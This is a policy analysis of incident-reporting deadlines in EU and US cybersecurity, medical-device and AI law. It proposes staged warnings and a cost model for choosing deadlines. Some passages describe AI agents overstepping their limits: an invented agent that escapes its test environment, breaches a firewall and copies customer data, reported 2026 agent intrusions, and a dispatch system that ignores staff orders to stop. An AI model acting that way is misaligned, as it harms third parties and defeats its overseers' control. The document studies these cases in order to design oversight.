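| GDPR (EU, personal data) | Awareness of a personal data breach | 72 hours | Missing information in phases |
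| CIRCIA (US, critical infrastructure) | Reasonable belief that a covered incident occurred; for ransoms, the payment | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransoms | Updates when substantial new information emerges |
| SEC rule (US, listed companies) | A finding that the incident is material to investors | Four business days | An amendment with details that were missing |
| CERT-In directions (India) | Noticing the incident, or hearing of it from someone else | 6 hours | Further details as they become available |
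| CIP-008-6 (North American power grid) | A determination that the incident is reportable | 1 hour | Updates within seven days of learning more |

The power grid's one-hour deadline starts only once the operator determines that an incident is reportable. An operator that takes three days to determine this can file 73 hours after first noticing something wrong and still meet the deadline. India's six-hour rule, which runs from when the incident is noticed, would require a report on the first day.

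An hour is enough time partly because the rule requires so little information. *Everyone Needs AIR* (Vidal, Moradpoor and Maglaras, 2025) lists the contents as the effect on operations, how the attacker got in and how deep the intrusion went. The operator sends these details to the electricity industry's information-sharing centre and, in the United States, to the federal government. An AI developer could probably report equivalent facts almost as quickly, such as what the agent disrupted, how it left its operating envelope and which systems it reached.

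The rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023 is instead meant to protect investors, so it requires a public filing. After discovering an incident, the company must decide "without unreasonable delay" whether it is material, but the rule doesn't set a number of days for that decision. A rule like this is a poor model for safety warnings because a break-in that endangers thousands of people outside the company may barely affect a large company's share price.

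India's 2022 directions are unusual because they regulate evidence as well as reporting. Companies must keep logs for 180 days and synchronise their computers' clocks with designated time servers, which helps keep entries in the right order when logs are combined.

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 but left the details to CISA. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline for finishing it. Companies don't have to report under CIRCIA's 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines until a final rule takes effect.

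### Do short deadlines work?

Early experience with the GDPR and the SEC rule suggests that companies facing a short deadline often report too much. In September 2018, a few months after the GDPR took effect, a deputy UK information commissioner said his office was getting about 500 calls a week about data breaches. Roughly a third of the callers decided, after talking to his staff, that their breach didn't need reporting. He also complained that some of the reports were incomplete.

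In May 2024, the head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission's corporation finance division encouraged companies to stop using the entry for material incidents to report incidents they had not found to be material, because investors could mistake a precautionary report for bad news.

These remarks show that companies would rather file an unnecessary report than miss a deadline. This makes extra work for the authority but is better than companies not reporting at all, provided that someone can sort the reports quickly, as the British staff apparently did by telephone. We can't tell from the remarks how many companies miss the deadline. An authority can count late reports, but it can't calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many incidents companies never noticed or chose to hide.

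Duplicate reports are a more obvious problem. A US government review in 2023 counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, run by 22 agencies. Ruohonen, Rindell and Busetti (2025) find in *From Cyber Security Incident Management to Cyber Security Crisis Management* that recent EU laws substantially increase mandatory reporting, and note that critics often complain of fragmentation. Vidal and colleagues warn that overlapping industrial standards can produce duplicate reports with incompatible fields. Both papers analyse the text of the rules, so they explain why duplication is likely but don't measure how much staff time it wastes.

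Vidal and colleagues propose that a company keep one record of 25 items and give each audience, such as engineers, managers or regulators, only the items it needs. They tested the format on the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid, which cut power to about 225,000 customers. The test shows that the format can describe a known attack, but it doesn't show that tired staff would fill it in correctly during a new one.

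### One report for several laws

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting companies file a single incident report under several laws. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises the principle as "report once, share many". ENISA would run a single EU entry point and forward each report to the authorities entitled to it. According to Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package*, a report of a severe incident under the Cyber Resilience Act could also satisfy NIS2 if it contained the required information.

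Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* reports that several member states objected to the system because they considered it too complex and feared risks to information systems and national security. The national security concern is reasonable, because a single store of reports about weaknesses in Europe's power companies, banks and hospitals would be a valuable target for spies.

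On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed a position that would replace the single entry point with one in each country. Agence Europe describes a compromise under which ENISA would provide only an information point. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* adds that the Council wants clearer arrangements for incidents that cross borders. A company affected in one country would then file once for several laws, but one affected in five countries might still have to use five portals, depending on those arrangements.

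The same package would relax the GDPR, which requires organisations to report a personal data breach within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The Commission proposed requiring reports only when a high risk is likely, and allowing 96 hours, according to Mondaq's *Europe's Digital Omnibus*. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council supports both changes. Neither is law yet, so the 72-hour deadline still applies. The Council can negotiate with the European Parliament only once the Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

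A higher threshold should reduce the number of trivial reports. The extra day is harder to justify, since an organisation can already send what it knows within 72 hours and add the rest later.

Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* lists six regimes affected by the package: NIS2, the GDPR, DORA, the Cyber Resilience Act, and the EU's rules on critical entities and electronic identification. The list does not include the AI Act's reporting duties, so a developer whose agent causes a cyber incident would still have to report separately to the AI Office.

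### When the reporter's own system is the attacker

Staged reporting suits AI incidents because an AI developer, like the victim of a cyberattack, learns the important facts slowly. The details of cybersecurity reporting rules fit less well, because in a control incident the reporter's system causes the problem rather than being the target.

The forms are designed for deliberate attacks. In NIS2's early warning, a company must state whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act. If an AI agent broke in without instructions, the intrusion might be unlawful, but it is unclear whether it was malicious. The same ambiguity could prevent a report under the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers vulnerabilities exploited by a "malicious actor". A manufacturer could argue that an agent trying to finish its task is not a malicious actor, although the vulnerability is just as dangerous. Adding a field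 for "AI agent acting without instructions" would solve the problem with the NIS2 form, and regulators could solve the problem with the Cyber Resilience Act by confirming that such agents count as malicious actors.

An AI agent that breaks into a server leaves the same kinds of indicators of compromise in the logs as a human intruder, such as network addresses and stolen accounts, so other possible victims can search for them. Other AI developers need different information, such as the model version, the test environment and what the agent was trying to do.

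Legal protection for reporting is also less useful to an AI developer than to the victim of a cyberattack. The victim may have had poor security, but somebody else committed the attack. A developer reporting a control incident may be admitting that its own system committed an attack, so it gains little from a promise that the notice itself won't increase its liability.

The biggest difference is that cybersecurity laws mostly require the organisation that suffered the incident to report it, while only the developer may know that an AI agent caused it. NIS2 requires companies to warn the recipients of their own services, but this does not cover third parties whose servers an agent has entered.

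### An invented example: an agent in a cloud company

Suppose a Californian developer is testing a model that it already sells in the EU. On Monday 2 November, an agent running on the model leaves its test environment without being told to and uses a flaw in a firewall to get through it. The agent enters the servers of a cloud company based in Belgium, takes the company's service offline for five hours and copies customers' names and email addresses.

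The cloud company recognises a significant incident at 10:00 UTC that day and finds out about the copied data at 10:00 the next day. It sends its fuller notice on 4 November, a day early. The developer finds the agent's activity in its logs on 18 November and tells the cloud company at once.

| Who files | Rule | Recipient | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | NIS2, early warning | Belgian CSIRT | 3 November, 10:00 UTC |
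| Cloud company | NIS2, incident notification | Belgian CSIRT | 5 November, 10:00 UTC |
| Cloud company | GDPR | Data protection authority | 6 November, 10:00 UTC |
| Developer | EU Code of Practice, if it has signed | AI Office | 23 November, for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Cloud company | NIS2, final report | Belgian CSIRT | 4 December |
| Firewall's manufacturer | Cyber Resilience Act, if the agent counts as a malicious actor | ENISA's platform | First warning 24 hours after it learns of the exploitation |
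| Developer | US federal practices | NIST and NSA | Voluntary |
| Developer | SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | Probably nothing, because nobody was hurt |

Under NIS2, a cloud provider is regulated by the country where it has its main establishment, so the company reports only to Belgium even if half its customers are in Spain. If the agent had entered a bank's systems, DORA's deadlines would have applied instead of NIS2's.

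By 6 November, the cloud company has had to send three reports about an attack it can't explain, while the developer whose agent carried out the attack has sent none. In its first reports, the company will probably blame an unknown criminal. It can name the real cause only in the final report, and only because the developer got in touch. The stages work as intended here, since the early reports allowed the victim to get help without waiting for an explanation.

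But the developer's explanation of the agent goes to the AI Office, while the victim's account of the damage goes to the Belgian CSIRT. Unless the two authorities compare reports, they could count one incident as two. The developer could prevent this by asking the cloud company for the CSIRT's reference number and including it in its own report. Brömme observes that the AI Act, NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act use different thresholds and terms but all depend on reliable records of detection, impact and repair. A single timeline that gives the source of each entry could therefore supply most of the facts for every report.

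The example also assumes that the cloud company noticed the incident. If the agent had only copied the data and left the service running, the company might not have known until the developer called on 18 November, and all its deadlines would have started then. If the developer had not called, the deadlines might never have started, and the customers whose details the agent copied would have had no warning. The most useful addition to the cybersecurity rules would therefore be a duty on the developer to tell the victim directly.

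## How medicine reports harm from devices and drugs

When a patient gets worse, a doctor often can't tell whether the device, the drug or the disease is the cause. Medical rules therefore require companies to report harm that their product may have caused, and to look for patterns across many patients.

### Deadlines that depend on severity

The EU's main rules on devices are in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation. Under Article 87, a manufacturer must report a serious incident immediately once it has established that its device caused the incident, or that a causal link is reasonably possible. The article also sets outer limits, counted from when the manufacturer becomes aware:

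| Event | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious public health threat | 2 days |
| Death, or an unanticipated serious deterioration in a person's health | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The 15-day group includes many near misses. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2023-3* (2023), an EU guidance document, says serious incidents include those that "might have led" to death or serious deterioration in health. If an infusion pump starts to deliver ten times the right dose and a nurse stops it in time, the manufacturer has 15 days to report the incident, rather than the 10 it would have if the patient died.

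*Medical Devices*, a guide from Croatia's regulator, HALMED, advises manufacturers to consider medical plausibility, the opinion of healthcare professionals and similar past incidents when judging whether a link is possible. Under Article 87, a manufacturer that is still unsure whether the incident is reportable must report it anyway, within the same deadline.

Patients and clinicians can also report directly to the national authority, which must tell the manufacturer. The manufacturer must then file its own report or explain why the incident doesn't qualify, and the authority can overrule the manufacturer. This rule would be useful for AI, where the developer usually decides alone whether an incident qualifies.

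### How closely the AI Act follows

Much of Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act repeats these provisions almost word for word. Both laws set a general limit of 15 days and accept an incomplete first report. Both also forbid a company to alter the product "in a way which may affect any subsequent evaluation of the causes" before telling the authority. The similar wording makes it very likely that the drafters copied the device rules, which Article 73 cites by number, but no known drafting document confirms this.

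The differences are mostly in what triggers a report:

| | Medical Device Regulation | AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Event that could have caused serious harm but didn't | Reportable | Not reportable |
| 2-day limit | Serious public health threat | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement of laws protecting individuals |
| 10-day limit | Death or unanticipated serious deterioration | Death only |
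| Company unsure whether the incident qualifies | Must report anyway | No equivalent rule |
| Rise in less serious incidents | Trend report | No equivalent rule |
| Corrective action on products in use | Public safety notice to users | No equivalent rule |

The device rule for unsure companies would have helped in the earlier dosing software example, where a hospital reported a death on 1 March but an engineer did not see a possible connection until 12 March. A company that recognised on 1 March that its software might be involved would have had to report by 11 March, even if its engineers had found no fault.

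If a medical device contains AI, Article 73 applies only to breaches of fundamental rights, and the device rules cover injuries. One fault could lead to reports under both laws. For example, a scanner that misses more tumours in women than in men could injure patients and discriminate unlawfully.

The deadlines in the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation may soon differ. The Regulation cut the general limit from 30 days to 15, according to the training company Oriel STAT A MATRIX. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed returning to 30 days for incidents that involve no public health threat, death or serious deterioration, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*. The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the wider reform on 3 December 2026, and the full Parliament was expected to vote later that month, according to Calea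 Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. If the longer limit becomes law, the Regulation will allow 30 days for these incidents, while the AI Act will keep the 15-day limit that was probably modelled on the Regulation's.

### The American rules

In the United States, device makers and hospitals report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) under Part 803 of its regulations. A separate rule, section 312.32, covers drugs in clinical trials.

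| Who reports | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Device manufacturer | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again | 30 calendar days |
| Device manufacturer | Event that requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health | 5 work days |
| Hospital or similar facility | Death or serious injury | 10 work days |
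| Sponsor of a drug trial | Unexpected suspected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening | 7 calendar days |
| Sponsor of a drug trial | Other serious and unexpected suspected reaction | 15 calendar days |

The five-day rule depends on whether other people are in danger as well as on how badly someone was hurt. A manufacturer may have 30 days to report a death if nothing needs urgent repair, but only five work days to report a malfunction that hurt nobody if the same fault threatens thousands of other patients and needs fixing. An AI law could use the same test. If an agent escapes through a weakness that other developers' test environments share, those developers need to know quickly, even if the escape did no damage.

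The drug-trial deadlines also start at different points. The sponsor, usually a drug company, counts the seven days for the most dangerous reactions from when it first receives the information, so it can't gain time by deliberating. It counts the 15 days from when it determines that the reaction qualifies.

### How often manufacturers report late

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) measured how long manufacturers took to send their first reports to the FDA. It covered about 4.4 million reports from 3,028 manufacturers, received between September 2019 and December 2022. About 65% were of malfunctions rather than deaths or injuries, so the FDA was handling millions of reports of near misses.

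Manufacturers sent 71% of the reports within 30 days, according to a press release, BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*. Another 13.5%, or about 600,000, were late, and the remaining 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. (The release's headline figure of 1.2 million late reports includes the undated ones.)

Two-thirds of the late reports came more than six months after the manufacturer was notified, long after the deadline. Manufacturers sent 7% of reports of deaths late, compared with 13% for injuries and 14% for malfunctions. This suggests that they gave some priority to the worst outcomes, but the FDA still heard about 1,004 deaths late. Among dated reports, 22.4% of those for high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% for low-risk devices.

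Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. BD, which makes infusion pumps, was among the manufacturers with the most late reports. Its spokesperson told MedTech Dive, a trade publication, that they came from a review of two million old service records after an inspection in March 2020. BD has an interest in this explanation, but if it is right, some of the late reports in the study came from a company finally looking through its records, as AI developers did in 2026.

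Other delays are harder to excuse. An investigation by the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and ProPublica, cited by MedTech Dive, found that Philips had accumulated thousands of reports about its breathing machines before it notified the FDA. The company recalled more than 15 million machines in 2021 because foam inside them was breaking down.

The study can't show why manufacturers were late or how many patients the delays harmed, and it relies on dates the manufacturers supplied. Its results suggest that most companies can meet a 30-day deadline and that a few can badly damage the record. The researchers want the FDA to make the notification date mandatory and to act against repeat offenders. An AI authority could easily require that date from the start by having its online form reject reports without one.

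### What clinicians don't report

Manufacturers can report only what they hear about, and clinicians often don't tell them. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* combined surveys of healthcare professionals and found that about 45% had encountered harm or problems involving a device, but only about 17% had ever reported any. The two figures come from overlapping but different sets of surveys, whose results varied widely, so the gap is only a rough estimate.

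Some clinicians don't know where to report device problems. At one Saudi hospital, over 66% of the intensive care nurses surveyed had experienced technical or use errors with devices, but only 2% could name the national reporting system, according to *Reporting adverse events related to medical devices*. This may help explain why the Saudi authority received only 114 reports in 2017.

AI laws that place the reporting duty on developers have the same weakness. A clerk who notices that a benefits system is rejecting valid claims may not know who built it. The deployer could at least give staff one internal address for reporting such problems and forward their reports to the developer.

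### Devices that contain AI

By June 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring them after sale. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how reporting works for such devices, linking 823 of them to 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023.

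Two products, one that identifies microbes from patient samples and one that measures blood sugar, accounted for 594 of the reports. Their manufacturers may have been more diligent about reporting or had more users, so the counts don't show that these products are the most dangerous. A heart-monitoring system had only two reports, but both concerned emergency alerts that had failed to reach the intended recipients.

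Many of the reports were also too incomplete to explain a failure. None gave the location of the event, and 32% lacked its date, compared with about 22% of device reports in general. Location matters for AI because a system that works in one hospital may do badly in another with different patients.

Even completed fields could mislead, because the form recorded what happened to the patient, which is a poor guide to what the AI did. The database listed two deaths, but nothing in either narrative suggested that the device was involved. In another case, software that analyses blood flow to the heart appeared to have missed a patient's disease. The manufacturer recorded an injury, then found that one of its analysts had made the mistake.

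More careful form-filling would not solve the larger problem. Babic and colleagues describe several failures that don't count as reportable events:

- *Concept drift*: the relationship between a patient's data and the right answer changes, for example because doctors start using a triage tool in intensive care that its developer tested on general patients.
- *Covariate shift*: the mix of patients changes, so the system meets more people unlike those it learned from.
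- *Instability*: two patients who are alike in every medically relevant way get very different results.
- *Poor performance in a subgroup*: the system works well on average but badly for some group of patients.

Suppose that a hypothetical software tool finds 900 of 1,000 skin cancers, which looks acceptable. It finds 95% of the cancers in patients with lighter skin (855 of 900) but only 45% of those in patients with darker skin (45 of 100). A doctor who sees one missed cancer in a darker-skinned patient cannot tell that the software misses more than half of the cancers in such patients. Even if the doctor reports it, the report will look like a report of any other missed cancer.

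Inaccurate probabilities cause a similar difficulty, because nobody could discover them from one patient's report. If a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient is healthy, the estimate may still be right, because one in five patients given that estimate should be healthy. But if the device gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are badly wrong.

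Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers file quarterly updates on important changes to training data or conditions of use, and on checks for instability. They also suggest labels that show which groups the developer tested the device on. The proposals are sensible, but nobody has yet shown that they would catch failures sooner.

### Harm that only statistics can show

Medicine already has ways to report patterns. Article 88 of the EU Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to submit a *trend report* when non-serious incidents or expected side effects show a statistically significant increase in frequency or severity, if the increase could create an unacceptable risk. The manufacturer must choose its statistical method and observation period in advance and compare the results with the rate it predicted.

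Suppose the maker of software that reads X-rays expects it to miss 10 minor fractures in every 10,000 scans. In March, it misses 12 in 10,000 scans. If the true rate hasn't changed, chance alone would produce 12 or more misses about three times in ten, so there is little reason to worry. In June, it misses 25 in 10,000. Chance would produce 25 or more less than once in 10,000 months, so something has probably changed, although each miss looks ordinary on its own.

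The comparison works only if the manufacturer knows the number of scans. If hospitals had used the software on 25,000 scans in June, the manufacturer would have expected 25 misses. For this reason, the *periodic safety update report*, which makers of higher-risk devices must regularly produce, includes sales figures and an estimate of how many people use the device.

A manufacturer can agree with the authorities to file periodic summaries instead of a separate report for each case if a type of serious incident is common and well documented, or if the manufacturer has found its root cause.

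The US rule on drug trials addresses the same uncertainty by tying reporting to how strongly a single case suggests that the drug caused the harm. One case of severe liver injury may be enough for an expedited report, because such injuries are rare and drugs are a well-known cause. One heart attack in a trial of elderly patients is much weaker evidence, because some of them would have had one without the drug. The sponsor reports heart attacks when an analysis of the whole trial shows that they are more frequent among patients taking the drug.

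### Which AI harms need trend reports

The intrusions and escapes of 2026 resemble the liver injury in that a single report is enough to raise the alarm, because one log can show that an agent entered someone else's server.

Many harms from AI systems in everyday use are more like the heart attacks. An applicant rejected by recruitment software can't tell whether it rejects women more often than equally qualified men. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering in 2025, any one reply could have passed for ordinary politeness. If a chatbot's user becomes severely depressed, the conversation may have contributed, or the user may have turned to the chatbot because they were already ill. A law that only requires reports of individual incidents will miss much of this harm.

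A trend report for AI would need a count of uses as well as problems. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about public incident databases, where a rise in reports may mean more danger, more use or more press coverage. The paper could calculate crash rates for self-driving cars because California collects data on the miles driven. For deepfakes, it had to estimate use from the number of people who had bookmarked the software on the code-sharing site GitHub, which is a very rough substitute.

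A company that runs a model on its own servers can count exactly how often the model is used, but failures are harder to count. For example, the maker of recruitment software seldom learns whether a rejected applicant would have done the job well, though it can compare rejection rates between groups with similar qualifications. Developers that let others download their models can't reliably count uses or failures.

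A developer could also predict a high rate of problems so that it never has to report an increase. The authority should therefore see the predicted rate, and the test results it is based on, before the system goes on sale.

Checking many subgroups also produces false alarms. If a developer tests 20 independent groups and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing is wrong. To reduce that risk, it could use a stricter threshold for each group or check whether the difference appears again in the next quarter's data. Waiting a quarter is reasonable for a small difference in rejection rates, but not for a sign that a chatbot is encouraging suicide.

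## How short the deadlines should be

AI laws give developers between 24 hours and 15 days to file a first report. A long deadline can leave people exposed to a danger they could have avoided, while a short one can lead developers to fill the report with guesses and take engineers away from stopping the harm. The right balance differs between incidents, so most of the laws set more than one deadline.

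### The deadlines in AI law

| Rule | 24 hours | 2 to 5 days | 7 to 10 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | – | 2 days: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 10 days: death | Other serious incidents |
| EU Code of Practice | – | 2 days: disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days: serious cybersecurity breach | 10 days: death | Other serious incidents |
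| SB 53 (California) | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | – | – | Other critical safety incidents |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Apparently the same as SB 53 | 72 hours: other critical safety incidents | – | – |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Imminent danger | 72 hours: other critical safety incidents | – | – |
| Moran bill (US, proposed) | – | – | 7 days | – |

The two EU rules are so similar that online summaries often mix them up. The Code has a five-day limit that Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act lacks. Unlike the Code, Article 73 covers a *widespread infringement*, which is roughly a breach of laws protecting individuals that affects people in several member states.

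The final text of New York's RAISE Act settles an earlier doubt about when its 72 hours begin. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, quotes the text as starting the clock either when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. The second starting point would serve no purpose if it couldn't start the clock before the first, so a developer probably can't gain time by delaying its determination. The 24-hour limit is less certain because it comes from *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, an encyclopedia-style article on Kris Yotam's wiki, rather than from the statute.

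Representative Nathaniel Moran proposed a bill in June 2026 that would require a report within seven days, followed by notice to Congress within 48 hours.

The EU sets its deadlines mostly by the kind of harm that has occurred, while the states set theirs by whether more harm is about to occur. The states' test is better for deciding how fast to send a warning. If the developer has already fixed a fault that caused a death, the report can wait a few days without endangering anyone else. But an agent that is still moving through other companies' servers can do more harm with every hour the warning is delayed, even if it has killed nobody.

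The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies this test too late, however. Its 24-hour duty covers only critical safety incidents, and loss of control doesn't count as one until it has hurt someone. A developer that loses control of a model in a hospital's network therefore doesn't have to warn anyone under this clause until a patient is hurt, unless the model also deceived the developer in the way the law describes. Removing the injury condition from the definition would fix the 24-hour rule as well.

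### One incident under every rule

Suppose a Californian company builds an ambulance-dispatch system on its own frontier model and sells it in Europe. The incident and the legal situation are both invented. Assume that every law in the table is fully in force and covers the company, that the company has signed the Code, and that Congress has passed Moran's bill.

At 09:00 UTC on 1 March, the company learns that its system in Dublin kept redirecting ambulances after staff had ordered it to stop. One patient suffered a serious injury because an ambulance came late. The same system is running in two other cities, so more people may be in imminent danger. The Dublin staff go back to dispatching by hand, so the disruption is not irreversible. The patient dies on 4 March, and the company resolves the incident on 20 April.

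| Latest date | What has to happen | Rule | Days since the company knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March, 09:00 | The company warns of the imminent danger | SB 53, SB 315 and apparently the RAISE Act | 1 |
| 4 March, 09:00 | It reports to New York and Illinois | RAISE Act, SB 315 | 3 |
| 8 March | It files a federal report | Moran bill | 7 |
| 10 March | Congress receives notice | Moran bill | 9 |
| 11 March | The company files two first reports in the EU | Article 73, Code of Practice | 10 |
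| 16 March | It reports to California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 | 15 |
| 18 March | The EU authority takes appropriate measures, if it received the report on 11 March | Article 73 | 17 |
| 8 April | The company updates the AI Office | Code of Practice | 38 |
| 19 June | It sends the AI Office a final report | Code of Practice | 110 |

The patient's death brings the EU deadlines forward. On 1 March, the company knew of a serious injury and had until 16 March to report it. After the death, a 10-day limit applies. In the table, the 10 days run from 1 March because the company learned of the incident then. The company could argue under Article 73 that it became aware of a reportable death only on 4 March, which would give it until 14 March.

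A company would have to report a death in Dublin to New York a week before it had to report it to the EU authority. The warning under SB 53 might reach Ireland sooner, since the company must send it to whichever authority is appropriate for the incident, including a public safety agency with jurisdiction. But the company would have to work out within a day which agency that was.

The company could owe up to nine first notices, counting warnings and reports. In practice, it would probably write one account by 4 March and adapt it for each recipient. The New York and Illinois deadlines therefore determine when a company covered by all these laws must have its account ready, and the longer deadlines elsewhere mostly allow it to wait before sending a finished document. A developer that has to report to New York within 72 hours loses very little by reporting to California on the same day.

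SB 53 already offers one way to reduce the number of filings. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and a developer that complies with that law also satisfies California's. A seven-day federal limit would be stricter than California's 15 days, but it would not replace the 24-hour warning.

### What an hour of delay costs

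A prompt report is most useful while the harm is still spreading. In the Dublin example, the operators in the other two cities can switch to manual dispatch as soon as they hear about the fault. If the company had already shut the system down everywhere, a report on the second day would be hardly more useful than one on the fifth.

Speed also matters when others share the weakness, as the four AI companies that used the same testing contractor apparently did. In such cases, the deadline should depend on who else is exposed, even if the reporting company has fully fixed its own systems.

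A third reason for speed is to preserve evidence. The owner of an affected system may delete its logs unless someone explains why they matter, so notifying that owner may be most urgent.

Longer deadlines also have advantages. Early guesses about the cause can be wrong, as in the invented office-supplies case, and writing a report takes time from the engineers who understand the system when they are most needed elsewhere.

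A simple cost model shows how these considerations pull against each other. All its numbers are invented. Suppose a developer sends its report T hours after discovering an incident:

cost = aT + b·exp(−kT)

The first part is the harm that a report would have prevented, which grows by *a* with each hour of waiting. The second part is the problems caused by reporting before the facts are clear, such as false leads and lost engineering time. This part equals *b* for a report sent at once and shrinks as staff learn more. A larger *k* means they learn faster.

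The cost is lowest when one more hour of waiting adds as much as it saves, so that a = bk·exp(−kT). Solving for T gives:

T = ln(bk/a)/k

If *a* exceeds *bk*, waiting costs more than it saves from the first moment, and the developer should report at once.

Let b be 100 and k be 0.05 per hour, so the loss from a premature report halves about every 14 hours. The table gives the total loss for three kinds of incident.

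| Cost of each hour's delay (a) | Best time to report | Cost at the best time | Cost at 24 hours | Cost at 72 hours | Cost at 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (contained) | 78 hours | 10 | 33 | 10 | 36 |
| 1 (some people still exposed) | 32 hours | 52 | 54 | 75 | 360 |
| 6 (spreading fast) | At once | 100 | 174 | 435 | 2,160 |

Raising the hourly cost tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, makes the best reporting time less than two days earlier, because most of the learning happens early. With these numbers, 72 hours is almost ideal for the contained incident, acceptable for the middle one and far too long for the one that is spreading, so no single deadline suits all three.

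A fifteen-day deadline does badly in every row, but this depends on how fast staff learn. If k were 0.005, making the investigation ten times slower, the best time to report the contained incident would be 322 hours, or about 13 days. Such a slow investigation may be realistic for a fault that only a long statistical analysis can reveal, but it is much less realistic for an intrusion, where staff may learn from the logs on the first day whose server the agent entered.

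The model can also explain why companies wait too long to report if left to themselves. The company bears most of the harm from a premature report, while most of the harm from delay falls on strangers. Suppose that each hour of delay does 1 unit of harm in total, and the company bears only 0.1 of it. It is then best for the company to report at 78 hours, but best for everyone as a whole if it reports at 32. A legal deadline makes up for some of that difference.

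Real harm doesn't grow at a steady hourly rate. An intrusion might do no harm for a week and then a great deal when someone uses a stolen password, and evidence can vanish overnight when a server clears its logs. Nobody has measured a, b or k for AI incidents, so lawmakers can't use the model to choose a number of hours, but they can use it to see which facts would change the answer.

### Two reports instead of one

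Splitting the report avoids most of this conflict. In the middle row of the table, the best single report costs 52. Suppose the developer could first send a two-sentence warning, which costs 10 because it makes few claims that could turn out to be wrong. The developer should send it at once, since each hour of waiting costs 1 and saves at most 0.5. If the warning prevents nine-tenths of the harm from further delay, the full report can follow after 78 hours at a cost of about 10, bringing the total to about 20.

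The saving depends on keeping the warning short, because a developer that has to complete a long form for its first notice is again filing a single report under pressure. The recipient must also read the warning promptly and act on it for early notice to prevent anything.

AI laws use stages unevenly:

- The Code of Practice has the fullest sequence. After the first report, a signatory sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days.
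- Article 73 allows an incomplete first report followed by a complete one, but gives no date for the second.
- SB 53 requires only one report, apart from the warning of imminent danger, and leaves amendments to the developer.

The Code's final deadline falls 60 days after an incident is resolved, so a developer that never resolves the incident never reaches it. The four-weekly updates make this less serious, because the AI Office can see that a case is dragging on and ask why. Article 73 has no such safeguard, so a company could file a short, vague report within 15 days and then argue about how much longer it reasonably needs. A fixed deadline for the complete report, with extensions on request, would prevent this.

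The receiving authority should have a deadline as well. Article 73 gives it seven days after receiving the report to take appropriate measures. Together with the developer's limit, this allows up to 22 days between the developer learning of an ordinary serious incident and official action, or nine days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. Moran's bill would add a deadline for telling Congress, but that helps oversight more than it protects victims. NIS2's requirement that cybersecurity teams reply within 24 hours is a better model, because the reply can include help.

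A proposal from April 2026 would set deadlines ranging from 24 hours to 15 days, the same two limits California already uses. The range is reasonable, but it leaves open which incidents should get the shorter deadlines, and 15 days is too long for a first notice of an intrusion by an agent. It would be better to require a warning within 24 hours if the danger continues or others share the weakness, and an initial report within 72 hours for every other incident that needs individual attention. The Code's updates and final report could follow. Cybersecurity rules show that companies can meet such deadlines, though they don't prove that these are the best ones.

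### Are short deadlines worth the trouble?

The best-supported objection to short deadlines is that early reports are often wrong. But more time alone doesn't prevent errors: OpenAI's email about the Medicare intrusion was late and still inaccurate. Errors do the most damage when companies have to choose a cause or estimate the harm on a form before they have investigated, so fixing the form is at least as important as fixing the deadline.

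The objection that shorter deadlines would overload the authority is weaker. Shorter deadlines don't increase the number of incidents, but companies file more precautionary reports because they have less time to rule events out. This happened in the GDPR's first months, but an AI authority could probably cope as long as the short deadline didn't cover routine near misses.

Lawyers may also respond to a short deadline by removing anything uncertain from the report, because a statement that an agent "may have" taken medical records could appear in a lawsuit a year later. Telling them to be more open won't change the risk to their client. Legal protection for honest early statements would help more than a few extra days, since a report could still be used against the client if it were filed on the tenth day instead of the third.

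AI agents act in minutes, but this is a weaker argument for short deadlines than supporters suggest. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents a week after the attack had ended, so neither a one-hour nor a one-week deadline could have interrupted them. Only monitoring that stops agents automatically is fast enough to do that.

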